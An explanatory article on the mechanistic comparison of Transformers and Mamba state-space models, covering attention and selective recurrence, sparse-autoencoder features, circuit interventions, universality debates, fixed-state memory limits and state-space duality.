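# Mechanistic similarity between Transformers and state-space models such as Mamba

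## How Transformers and Mamba carry information forward, and how their mechanisms can be compared

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The right continuation may depend on something a few words back or several pages back, so the model needs a way to carry information forward from earlier tokens. The Transformer, the network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, stores a record of every earlier token and searches all of these records at every step. A state-space model (SSM) instead stores a fixed-size array of numbers, the SSM state, and updates it with each token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the best-known family of SSMs for language.

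Mamba models and Transformers of the same size, trained on the same text, predict ordinary prose about equally well. This similar performance could come from the same internal computation or from two unrelated ones. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside a network, has tools for telling these cases apart, though researchers developed most of them on Transformers.

### How a Transformer looks back

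A Transformer starts by replacing each token with a vector, which in a small model is a list of 768 numbers. Every layer then computes an update from the vectors and adds it on. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream after $\ell$ layers as a plain sum. At position $t$ it is

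$$r_t^{(\ell)} = r_t^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_{k,t} + \text{MLP}_{k,t}\right)$$

where $\text{Attn}$ and $\text{MLP}$ are the outputs of the two parts of each layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Because every part adds to the same vector, researchers can work out how much each one contributed to the final vector, from which the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

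The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function, and then a second matrix multiplication. Only the attention part moves information between positions.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual-stream vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The key acts as a label, the query as a search term, and the value as the content behind the label. To update position $t$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position up to $t$, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights:

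$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $o_t$ is what the head adds to the residual stream. The weights are positive and sum to one. Softmax exaggerates differences between scores, so scaled scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. A head can therefore copy the value of one earlier token, however far back, to the current position with little mixed in from other tokens.

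While it generates text, a Transformer has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, since any later query may match them. This store, the KV cache, grows by the same amount with every token, and the work per new token grows with it. According to Gu and Dao, attention is both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all.

### One Mamba layer, step by step

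A Mamba layer also takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish et al., 2026) describes the computation in between in a few lines of algebra. The account below covers the original version, Mamba-1.

The layer first multiplies $r_t$ by two learned matrices. This input projection produces two vectors, $u_t$ and $z_t$, each usually twice as wide as the stream. Each entry of these vectors is called a channel. The memory part of the layer uses $u_t$, and the layer uses $z_t$ only at the end.

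Next comes the short convolution. In each channel separately, it replaces the current value with a weighted sum of that value and the three before it, and then applies SiLU, a smooth function that lets large positive numbers through and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero:

$$x_t = \text{SiLU}(w_0 \odot u_t + w_1 \odot u_{t-1} + w_2 \odot u_{t-2} + w_3 \odot u_{t-3})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The convolution spans only four positions and uses the same weights $w$ for every text. It mixes each token's information with that of the tokens just before it, and the SSM receives the result.

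From $x_t$ the layer computes three more quantities: a step size $\Delta_t$ for each channel, and two vectors $\hat{B}_t$ and $C_t$ that all channels share. The step size is the delta gate, and it is always positive. Then each channel updates its own small state $h_t$, a list of $N$ numbers:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

The channel's output is $y_t = C_t^{\top} h_t$, and the step size enters the update through

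$$A_t = \exp(\Delta_t A), \qquad B_t = \Delta_t \hat{B}_t$$

The learned matrix $A$ is diagonal with negative entries, so $A_t$ multiplies each number in the old state by a factor between 0 and 1. $B_t$ determines where in the state the new input goes, and $C_t$ determines which mixture of the stored numbers becomes the output.

The delta gate enters both halves of the update. Take a state entry with $A = -1$. At $\Delta_t = 0.01$ the entry keeps 99 per cent of its old value and the new token barely registers. A hundred such tokens in a row still leave about 37 per cent. At $\Delta_t = 3$ only 5 per cent of the old value survives and the new token dominates. A large step thus resets the state and a small one preserves it. Gu and Dao prove that for a state of one number, with $A=-1$ and $\hat{B}_t=1$, the update becomes the gate of older recurrent networks,

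$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

with $g_t$ between 0 and 1 and dependent on the current input. Their proof uses a slightly more elaborate formula for $B_t$. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, point out that the released code for Mamba-1 and its successor uses the simple product above, and they supply the derivation that it had lacked.

Last comes the output gate. The layer adds to $y_t$ a direct, rescaled copy of $x_t$, multiplies the result channel by channel with $\text{SiLU}(z_t)$, and projects it back to the width of the stream:

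$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + W_{\text{out}}\big(y_t \odot \text{SiLU}(z_t)\big)$$

Where $z_t$ is near zero or strongly negative, the channel contributes next to nothing, whatever its state holds.

Mamba's two gates are easy to confuse. The output gate only scales what a position has already received, while the input-dependent recurrence controls what passes from one position to another, a property Gu and Dao call selectivity. They tested the two separately on Selective Copying, a task in which a model has to reproduce certain tokens that lie at random distances among filler. An older SSM layer, with the same step size and projections for every token and no output gate, reached 18.3 per cent accuracy. Putting that layer into the full gated Mamba block raised accuracy to 56.4 per cent. Making $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the input instead, without an output gate, raised it to 97.0 per cent, and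 both changes together gave 99.8 per cent.

Selectivity has a limit that attention does not, because a Mamba layer has to set $\Delta_t$ and $B_t$ when a token arrives, before any later question about that token appears. $C_t$ can adapt the read-out to the question, but it can only recover what the state still contains.

### Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the missing MLP

Mamba-1 has no separate MLP layers because Gu and Dao merged the MLP into the Mamba layer, whose widened projections and output gate resemble those of a gated MLP. At stream width $d$, a Mamba-1 layer has about $6d^2$ parameters, compared with $12d^2$ for a Transformer's pair of attention and MLP, so a Mamba-1 model of equal size has about twice as many layers. For example, *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia-160M, a 12-layer Transformer, with a 24-layer Mamba-1 model of 130 million parameters. Layer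 6 of Pythia is at the same relative depth as layer 12 of Mamba. A single Mamba layer also does two jobs that a Transformer divides between attention and MLP, which complicates pairing layers one to one.

Both models have a stream width of 768, which allows a rough comparison of their memories. Pythia's cache grows by $2 \times 768 \times 12 = 18{,}432$ numbers with each token. If every Mamba channel keeps 16 numbers, the states of all 24 layers total $1{,}536 \times 16 \times 24 = 589{,}824$ numbers, regardless of the length of the text. Pythia's cache exceeds this total after 32 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, the text length used to train both models, the cache is 64 times as large as Mamba's states.

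In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) redesigned the Mamba layer as Mamba-2. In Mamba-1, each channel has its own delta gate, and the $N$ numbers in its state can decay at different rates. Mamba-2 groups the channels into heads, typically of 64 or 128 channels, and one number per head sets the decay of that head's entire state. It also computes $\Delta_t$, $\hat{B}_t$ and $C_t$ directly from the layer's input, in parallel with the other projections, whereas Mamba-1 derives them from the convolved $x_t$. (Lahoti and colleagues note that many such models also pass $B$ and $C$ through a short convolution.) An extra normalisation step before the output projection keeps larger models stable in training. Dao and Gu accept a slight loss of expressive power in exchange for a core computation that runs two to eight times faster and allows states at least eight times as large. The simpler decay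 also lets them write the layer as a kind of attention matrix.

Mamba-3, which Lahoti and colleagues released in March 2026, moves part of the way back to the Transformer's layout, with MLP blocks between the Mamba blocks. It also drops the short convolution. In place of it, the recurrence itself writes a blend of two neighbouring tokens into the state,

$$h_t = A_t\big(h_{t-1} + (1-\lambda_t)\,\Delta_t \hat{B}_{t-1}x_{t-1}\big) + \lambda_t\,\Delta_t \hat{B}_t x_t$$

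Here $\lambda_t$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input, sets the proportions of the blend, and at $\lambda_t = 1$ the update is the same as in Mamba-2. Adding learned constants to $B$ and $C$ also helps. In models with 440 million parameters, this version reached a perplexity of 15.72 (a measure of prediction error; lower is better). Restoring the convolution gave 15.85, and removing both the blend and the constants gave 16.68. So some local mixing of neighbours seems to help, but it doesn't have to come from the convolution used in Mamba-1. Findings that depend on the short convolution may not carry over to newer models.

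### Features, circuits and interventions

Comparing the internals of two networks requires units that exist in both. Single neurons are a poor choice, partly because one neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Wang and colleagues also observe that Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a Transformer's MLP neurons.

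Researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent recognisable properties of the input. For example, Barez and colleagues describe how adding or subtracting a certain direction in the residual stream steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. They also require that manipulating a feature affect the output, because a direction may correlate with a property that the network never uses.

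A network may hold more features than its vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for a vast number of almost perpendicular directions, which interfere with each other only a little. Olah and colleagues found a neuron devoted to cars in InceptionV1, and the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues caution that neurons with several meanings can arise without it.

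The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for pulling such features apart. It is a small network that takes an activation vector $r$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$f_i(r) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot r + b_i), \qquad \hat{r} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(r)\, d_i$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is the strength with which it is active. Training minimises

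$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(r)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually hold each $d_i$ at length one, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, with no gain in sparsity. Wang and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features for vectors of 768 numbers. Some of the simplest features they found are active only on digits or punctuation marks.

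SAEs are useful for this comparison mainly because they require only vectors from the model, so the same procedure works on Mamba and on a Transformer. However, two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points give somewhat different dictionaries. Wang and colleagues add that an SAE may find only some of the true features, or blends of several, and that the features it misses could be the ones that differ between architectures.

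A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable algorithm. A small example is the car detector in InceptionV1, which combines window features at the top of an image region with wheel features at the bottom. A motif is a pattern of features or computation that recurs in different places. For example, InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then merges them. Olah and colleagues call this general pattern "unioning over cases".

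Showing that a circuit causes a behavior requires a causal intervention. In patching, a researcher replaces an internal activation with the one the model computed on a different input. For example, one prompt might ask which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and another might ask the same about the Colosseum. If copying a single activation from the second run into the first changes the answer from Paris to Rome, that activation carried the information that determined the answer. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used on Mamba, is stricter because the replacement acts only along chosen connections, while all others keep their original values.

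Patching has somewhat different effects in the two architectures. Replacing one key and value in a Transformer changes what a head can retrieve from one token, whereas replacing a Mamba layer's state changes everything that layer retains from before that point, except for the few positions within reach of the convolution. Tracing an effect to a particular token in Mamba therefore requires further patches on the inputs to the state.

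Ablation removes a component instead of replacing it, as patching does. For example, researchers might set one attention head's output to zero and count how many more answers the model gets wrong. The word is also used more loosely for building and training a model without the part in question. Lahoti and colleagues tested the short convolution this way. Koren and colleagues similarly removed the gates, nonlinear functions, normalisation and residual connections from a one-layer Mamba, and it could still solve associative recall, a synthetic task in which a model reads pairs of keys and values and must return the value for a given key. Such experiments show what suffices for a task, but showing that a full model does the task the same way requires separate tests. When researchers remove a component from a trained model, other components can take over its role, so a small drop in performance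 is weak evidence that the component was unused.

### The universality hypothesis and four levels of similarity

The universality hypothesis is the standard formulation of the idea that mechanisms recur across networks. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the last of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Their evidence was a handful of low-level visual features. Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, had appeared in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, all convolutional image models. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether such features were the rule or the exception.

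They also said that a convincing case would identify particular features in several models, rule out features that are only correlated with them, and then find the same structure of connections between the features in each model. Ruling out correlates matters because two features can rise and fall together and still differ in an important way, as when one detects fur texture and the other detects dog bodies. Few comparisons of Transformers with Mamba meet the full standard, and it helps to distinguish the levels at which two models can be alike.

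| Level | Two models are alike when | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | the same inputs lead to the same outputs | test scores, shared errors |
| Representation | both have features for the same properties of the text | matching SAE features |
| Algorithm | both reach the output by the same steps | patching and ablation |
| Components | corresponding parts carry out those steps | locating each step in a head, a convolution or a state |

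Suppose a text lists names with phone numbers and later asks for one of the numbers. A Transformer and Mamba may both answer correctly, and both may have a feature for digits that belong to a phone number. They may also follow the same steps, tying each number to its name and later using the name to look the number up, or one of them may do something else entirely. Even if the steps match, the Transformer would perform the lookup with an attention head, while Mamba would have to use its state and the read-out vector $C_t$. Since these components cannot be identical, they can be compared only by the roles they play.

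Models that match at one level may still differ at others. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, in which models converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They find more evidence for weak universality, in the form of patterns that recur across models and tasks. The evidence for strong universality comes largely from measures of representational similarity that recent studies have found fragile.

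Even similarity of behaviour depends on the test. Lahoti and colleagues trained a Transformer and a Mamba-2 model, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens. The Transformer averaged 55.4 per cent on a set of common language benchmarks, and Mamba-2 averaged 55.7. But on FDA, which tests extracting information from loosely structured documents, the Transformer scored 58.4 and Mamba-2 scored 23.7.

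How far universality extends determines how much of interpretability research will last. Olah and colleagues compared the extremes to a biology in which all species share the same kinds of cells, so that a catalogue of parts is worth compiling, and one in which each species' anatomy has to be worked out from scratch. The question is becoming practical because developers have started to combine attention with SSMs and related recurrent layers in hybrid models. Lahoti and colleagues cite large hybrids from the Kimi team, NVIDIA and Tencent's Hunyuan team that match pure Transformers and are much more efficient to run. These use layers such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent design with a fixed-size state. Lahoti and colleagues expect such layers to be used mainly in hybrids, where attention makes up for what a fixed-size state loses. Their own hybrids have five Mamba-3 layers for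 every attention layer, so an interpretability method that works only on attention would leave five-sixths of those layers unexamined.

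## Three views of how alike the two architectures are

Researchers who have compared Transformers with SSMs disagree about how much the architecture matters. Some argue that the training text largely determines what a model learns, whatever its architecture. Others argue that equal scores and similar-looking internals are weak evidence of similarity until someone has intervened on the computation. A third group focuses on memory and expects the two architectures to differ when a task requires exact recall of a long text. These groups make different claims about the networks and accept different kinds of evidence, so their views conflict less often than it first appears.

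### Convergence: the data decide what a model represents

A language model can lower its prediction error only by distinguishing contexts that continue differently. It helps to track whether a bracket is still open, whether the subject of the sentence is plural, or whether the text is in French. Because these are facts about the text, they are equally useful to a Transformer and to Mamba. Two networks that predict the same text equally well should therefore both learn to represent these facts, and the architecture should mainly affect how each network computes them.

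*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the most general version of this argument. It proposes that neural networks of all kinds, including separate models for images and for text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world behind their data. One reason it gives is that each additional task rules out some representations, so few remain that serve every task, and predicting the next token of varied text amounts to a great many tasks. It also argues that larger networks can get closer to the best solution whatever their design, and that deep networks favour simple solutions, which further reduces the number of representations they are likely to learn.

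They also work out an idealised case in which convergence follows mathematically. Suppose a network assigns a vector $f(a)$ to each observation $a$, and learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot products of its vectors satisfy

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur near each other and $c$ is a constant. The right-hand side depends on the statistics of the data and contains nothing about the network. Any two networks that reach this optimum therefore arrange their vectors in essentially the same way. As an illustration, Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same layout of colours from images, using which colours appear near each other, as from language models that had only read text.

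The proof does not cover next-token predictors such as Pythia and Mamba, and the evidence across images and text does not fully support the hypothesis. Huh and colleagues leave open whether their best alignment score, 0.16 out of 1, is high or low. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common similarity scores rise with the models' width and depth even when the representations are unrelated. Correcting for this removes most of the apparent global convergence, though items still have similar close neighbours across models. The convergence argument could still hold for a Transformer and a Mamba model even if it fails in general, because models with the same training text, tokens and task are a much easier case than an image model and a language model.

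Wang and colleagues compare the features of Transformers and Mamba. Their baseline is the difference between two Transformers that differ only in their random seed, since even these have somewhat different features. They find that changing the architecture adds little to this difference. Matching features also sit at about the same relative depth in both architectures, which leads them to conjecture that each model's internal organisation is a stretched or scaled version of a common pattern.

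In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) claim the closest similarity between the two architectures. They conclude that the statistics of language determine which concepts a model forms far more than the architecture does, with exceptions mainly for formatting and document boundaries. They argue that circuit analysis, feature steering and other methods developed on Transformers should therefore carry over to SSMs with little loss.

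That last step is a large one. Nagaraj and colleagues classify nearly all of Mamba's features as aligned, but they chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores and did not measure how much overlap would occur by chance. Feature matching also compares what models represent, whereas circuit analysis depends on how they compute. Barez and colleagues still list transfer beyond Transformers as an open problem in mechanistic interpretability.

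### Same function, different mechanism

Researchers who insist on causal tests think that benchmark comparisons can miss differences in how language models work, because a benchmark samples only some inputs and many algorithms can give the same answers on them. For example, a calculator that multiplies and one that looks up products in a stored table will agree on every product in the table, but only the first can multiply numbers outside it.

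*Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) makes this case using small models trained on associative recall. A model reads a sequence such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and has to answer 3 when the query is C. It could link each key to its value as it reads the pair and look the pair up later, which is induction. Or it could wait until the query arrives to make the association, which the paper calls direct retrieval. Accuracy does not distinguish the two, so the researchers corrupt the key, restore the original activation at a single position, and check whether the right answer comes back. If restoring the activation at the value's position is enough, the model had stored the association there.

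Transformers passed this test for induction, but Mamba failed it, although its accuracy was not much lower. The difference matters because direct retrieval should run out of capacity sooner as the number of pairs grows. But when Arora and colleagues intervened inside the Mamba layer, they found that its short convolution usually carried the key's information to the position of the next key. They concluded that Mamba performs a kind of induction, using different parts in a different place. Insisting on causal tests is therefore a commitment to a method, which can also reveal similarity that a coarser test missed.

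The same caution applies to representations. In many language models, the vectors for numbers have a component that repeats every ten numbers, so 7, 17 and 27 have something in common. This pattern alone does not show that the models have learned to represent the last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no model involved. It also found the pattern in an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, but a simple linear classifier could not recover the last digit from the LSTM's vectors. The vectors for numbers ending in 7, for example, varied so much that they overlapped with those for numbers ending in other digits.

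A Transformer and Gated DeltaNet, trained on the same text, had both the pattern and recoverable digits. Fu and colleagues call the shared pattern spectral convergence and the recoverable grouping geometric convergence. Only the grouping gives a model something it could readily compute with. Their result supports a similarity between attention and a modern recurrent layer, but it also shows that the shared pattern alone is weak evidence for one. A classifier's success in recovering the digits is not yet causal evidence that the models use them.

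Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, find a related problem within a single model. They ablated the Mamba-2 heads whose delta gates respond most selectively to the token that opens a text, and this damaged the model's predictions. Ablating a second set, chosen by a different rule and sharing almost no heads with the first, did at least as much damage, which suggests that the first set is not the only circuit for handling text boundaries. Other heads responded in much the same way to the opening token and to line breaks, yet ablating them had different effects.

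If several sets of heads qualify as the circuit in Mamba-2, matching one of them to a Transformer circuit is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems. Jiang and Zhang did not find this ambiguity in Mamba-1's channels or Pythia's attention heads, so it does not count against locating circuits in general. They suspect it arises because all channels in a Mamba-2 head share one delta gate.

### A fixed-size state forces different solutions

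The argument from memory needs no measurements of features or circuits. Once an SSM has read a text, everything it can still reproduce from that text has to come from its state. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this into a counting argument about copying. A state of $b$ bits can take at most $2^b$ different values, so it can lead to at most $2^b$ different copies. With a vocabulary of $D$ tokens there are $D^L$ possible texts of length $L$. If all of them are equally likely, then

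$$\text{share of texts copied correctly} \le \frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

The argument holds however the model updates its state, so it applies to any gate and any amount of training. The state has to grow for the model to handle longer texts.

A Transformer's KV cache grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that copies by finding the earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and producing the token that came next, and they find evidence that trained Transformers also copy this way. This method needs the whole text to be available, whereas an SSM has to select what to keep as it processes the text. On this view, the two models use different kinds of solution even if their features are similar.

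The bound alone does not explain every SSM failure. It applies to random strings, whereas ordinary prose has regularities that let a model compress it. Jelassi and colleagues also note that a state of only 1,000 numbers, at 32 bits each, can hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. When an SSM fails on a text short enough to fit in its state, the cause must be what it learned to store or read out. For such cases, Jelassi and colleagues rely on experiments, in which Transformers learned to copy from far fewer examples than SSMs did.

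*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) extends the argument to questions with one-token answers, where counting possible outputs no longer helps. When a recurrent neural network (RNN), a class that includes Mamba, reaches a question at the end of a text, its state is the only information it has about that text. If the question may concern any item in the text, the state must hold information about all of them.

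Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps, does not remove the obstacle, because the model still cannot go back and reread the text. The limit even affects tasks that do not look like recall, such as deciding whether a list of connections between points forms a tree (a connected network with no loops). This limit holds whenever memory grows more slowly than the text. But Wen and colleagues also prove that adding a single Transformer layer at the end of a recurrent network closes the gap. With chain of thought, the combined model can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

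### Where the views are compatible

All three views could be true of the same Transformer and Mamba model. When looking up a phone number in a list, the two models might share the relevant features but use different components for the lookup. They might also answer equally well when the list has ten entries, while only the Transformer remains reliable at several thousand.

Researchers seldom defend either extreme. Wang and colleagues expected the answer to lie "somewhere in the middle of the spectrum" between identical models and totally distinct algorithms. They concluded that Mamba and Transformers run the same induction algorithm, but in the same experiments they also identified the off-by-one motif, Mamba's tendency to write a token's information into its state one position late.

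Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) combine the positions most explicitly, in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*. They studied how large pretrained models answer multiple-choice questions. In both architectures, a gather head condenses each answer option into its last token, and an aggregate head in a later layer picks out the relevant option. But the SSMs' heads blur neighbouring tokens together, and SSMs need more of them. They attribute this weakness to fixed-size memory, so on their account both architectures use the same algorithm, but an SSM's state limits how well it can run it.

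They also address the apparent conflict with Arora and colleagues, who studied models with only a few layers, trained on synthetic tasks. They suggest that such models may learn mechanisms that do not appear in large models trained on ordinary text. This is plausible, but one of their two SSMs, Llamba-8B, was trained to imitate a Llama Transformer and may have acquired its mechanism that way. Falcon-Mamba-7B was not trained this way, so it is better evidence that SSMs develop gather-and-aggregate on their own.

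### The questions on which they part

Five disagreements remain, and experiments bear on each of them.

1. What does the shared algebra imply? A Mamba layer has an equivalent form as a matrix of weights on earlier tokens, much like attention. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses this matrix to identify a Mamba counterpart of the attention sink, the tendency of Transformer heads to put a large share of their weight on the first token. Jiang and Zhang, who measure a similar effect in the delta gate, maintain that it has a different cause, since softmax forces attention weights to sum to one and the gate has no such constraint.

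2. Do features match beyond those for single tokens? Wang and colleagues found that the closest matches are mostly single-token features. A model needs no memory of the past to recognise a comma, so these matches hardly test the architecture. Complex features match less well, but that is also true of two Transformers with different seeds.

3. Does a match come from the data alone? The periodic pattern in raw number counts shows that a model can reflect a regularity of its training text without having learned to use it. To find out what the network contributes, researchers have to vary the data and the architecture separately.

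4. Does "the same algorithm" survive causal tests? Much depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. "Tie the key to the value, then look it up" fits both architectures, while "store the key at the value's position" fits the Transformers that Arora and colleagues tested and almost none of their Mamba models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their own comparison of circuits is qualitative.

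5. Is the gap local or general? Bick and colleagues locate it in a few heads, whereas Jelassi and colleagues write of a "fundamental gap" between the architectures. Both could be right, if a limit that affects every SSM layer does harm only in the few places where a model needs exact recall. In that case a handful of attention layers would repair most of it.

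## What follows from writing a Mamba layer as an attention matrix

Simple substitution turns a Mamba layer's update rule into a matrix of weights on earlier tokens, which makes the layer look like attention. Researchers have used this matrix to draw attention maps for Mamba, to design Mamba-2, and to argue that Mamba and Transformers are closely related. The first two uses are better justified than the third.

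### Unrolling the recurrence

Start with an empty state and apply the update $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ three times:

$$h_3 = A_3 A_2 B_1 x_1 + A_3 B_2 x_2 + B_3 x_3$$

Multiplying by $C_3^{\top}$ turns this into the output $y_3$, which is therefore a weighted sum of the three inputs. The same holds at every position:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} M_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad M_{t,s} = C_t^{\top} A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{s+1} B_s$$

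From right to left in the weight, $B_s$ determines how the layer writes token $s$ into the state, the product of the $A$'s determines how much of that remains at position $t$, and $C_t$ determines how the layer reads the state there. When $s = t$, there are no $A$'s, so the weight is $C_t^{\top} B_t$.

Take a single channel whose state is one number. Let the decay factors be $a_2 = 0.5$ and $a_3 = 0.9$, the write strengths $b = (1, 1, 0.2)$ and the read strengths $c = (1, 1, 2)$. The matrix is then

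$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1.8 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The 1.8 in the last row, for example, is $c_3 a_3 b_2 = 2 \times 0.9 \times 1$. If all three inputs equal 1, the recurrence gives states of 1, 1.5 and 1.55 and outputs of 1, 1.5 and 3.1, which are also the row sums of $M$. The zeros mean that no token receives anything from a later one, as in a Transformer. Unlike rows of attention weights, though, the rows of $M$ don't have to sum to one.

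### Hidden attention

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) treats $M$ as an attention matrix that Mamba applies without explicitly constructing it. The paper matches $C_t$ to the query, $B_s$ (which includes the delta gate) to the key, and $x_s$ to the value. The decay product has no counterpart in ordinary attention. It makes the weight between two tokens depend on the tokens between them, which Ali and colleagues think may help Mamba use continuous stretches of context.

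In Mamba-1, each channel has its own attention matrix, which is a sum of $N$ inner matrices, one for each number in the channel's state. A tiny vision version of Mamba has 384 channels per layer where the comparable Transformer has three heads, so Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba has roughly $100N$ times as many matrices. But this ratio overstates their variety, because all channels in a layer share $\hat{B}$ and $C$, and their matrices differ only through the decay rates and the delta gate.

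For language, they compared maps from Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M by eye, using the first 64 tokens of test passages and layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. The maps looked similar, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. Before plotting, they took the absolute values of Mamba's weights and rescaled them, which hides the signs and row totals, two of the ways $M$ differs from attention.

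The maps did better at attribution, which means estimating which parts of an input a prediction depended on. One attribution method, attention rollout, averages the matrices within each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the results across layers. To test it on image classifiers, Ali and colleagues blacked out pixels in order of estimated importance and tracked the classifier's accuracy. When they removed the most important pixels first, accuracy should have fallen quickly, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. The area was 18.8 for Mamba and 20.6 for a Transformer. When they removed the least important pixels first, accuracy should have held up, so a larger area is better. The areas were 41.9 and 43.5. They caution against using these scores to rank the models, since Mamba may simply be more sensitive to blacked-out patches.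 The scores do support the conclusion that rollout is about as informative on hidden attention as on real attention.

### State-space duality

Dao and Gu asked which SSMs have an $M$ that is exactly the matrix of some known kind of attention. Their answer, structured state-space duality, restricts both the SSM and the attention.

On the SSM side, all the numbers in a head's state must decay at the same rate, as they do in Mamba-2, so that $A_t$ is a single number $a_t$ times the identity matrix. The decay then moves to the front of the formula:

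$$M_{t,s} = L_{t,s}\,(C_t \cdot B_s), \qquad L_{t,s} = a_t a_{t-1} \cdots a_{s+1}$$

A Mamba layer has the same formula as attention without the softmax, with $C$ as the queries, $B$ as the keys and $x$ as the values, if each query-key dot product is multiplied by an entry of the mask $L$. This entry shrinks as the gates between the two tokens close. If every $a_t$ equals 1, the result is linear attention, an older variant that also has no softmax.

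"Duality" refers to two ways of computing the same function. The attention method computes all the dot products, applies the mask and then sums the values, which takes work proportional to the square of the text's length. The recurrent method folds each key and value into a running state that each query reads from, which takes work proportional to the length. Mamba-2's training algorithm combines them by cutting the text into blocks, using the attention method inside each block and passing a state from one block to the next. Dao and Gu also prove a converse result, that if softmax-free masked attention of this kind can run as a recurrence with bounded memory, its mask must belong to the same family of matrices that SSMs produce.

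Mamba-1 fits less neatly because its state entries decay at different rates. No single mask factors out, so $M$ becomes a sum of $N$ differently masked terms. The result does not cover standard Transformers. Dao and Gu say that their model "does not generalize standard softmax attention", and they acknowledge in a footnote that the title *Transformers are SSMs* holds only for certain kinds of attention.

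### What the equivalence leaves out

In softmax attention, raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others. But the weight on token $s$ in $M$ depends only on how the layer wrote that token to the state, how much it decayed afterwards and how the layer reads the state now. Weights can also be negative, because $C_t \cdot B_s$ can have either sign. If $c_3$ were $-2$ in the example, the last row would be $(-0.9, -1.8, -0.4)$. A bright cell in a map of hidden attention therefore doesn't show a token's share of a total.

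The missing softmax also limits a theorem by Ali and colleagues that one Mamba channel can express every function that one Transformer head can. Their proof sets the decay to 1 and drops the softmax, so it covers only linear attention. To show that Mamba can do something a single head can't, they use the task of counting the ones since the last zero. The recurrence $h_t = x_t h_{t-1} + x_t$ computes this count directly. An attention head without position information fails because it must give the same output for 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 1, which contain the same tokens and end in the same one. The correct counts are 2 and 1. Real Transformers receive position information, so this half of the theorem is also narrower than it sounds.

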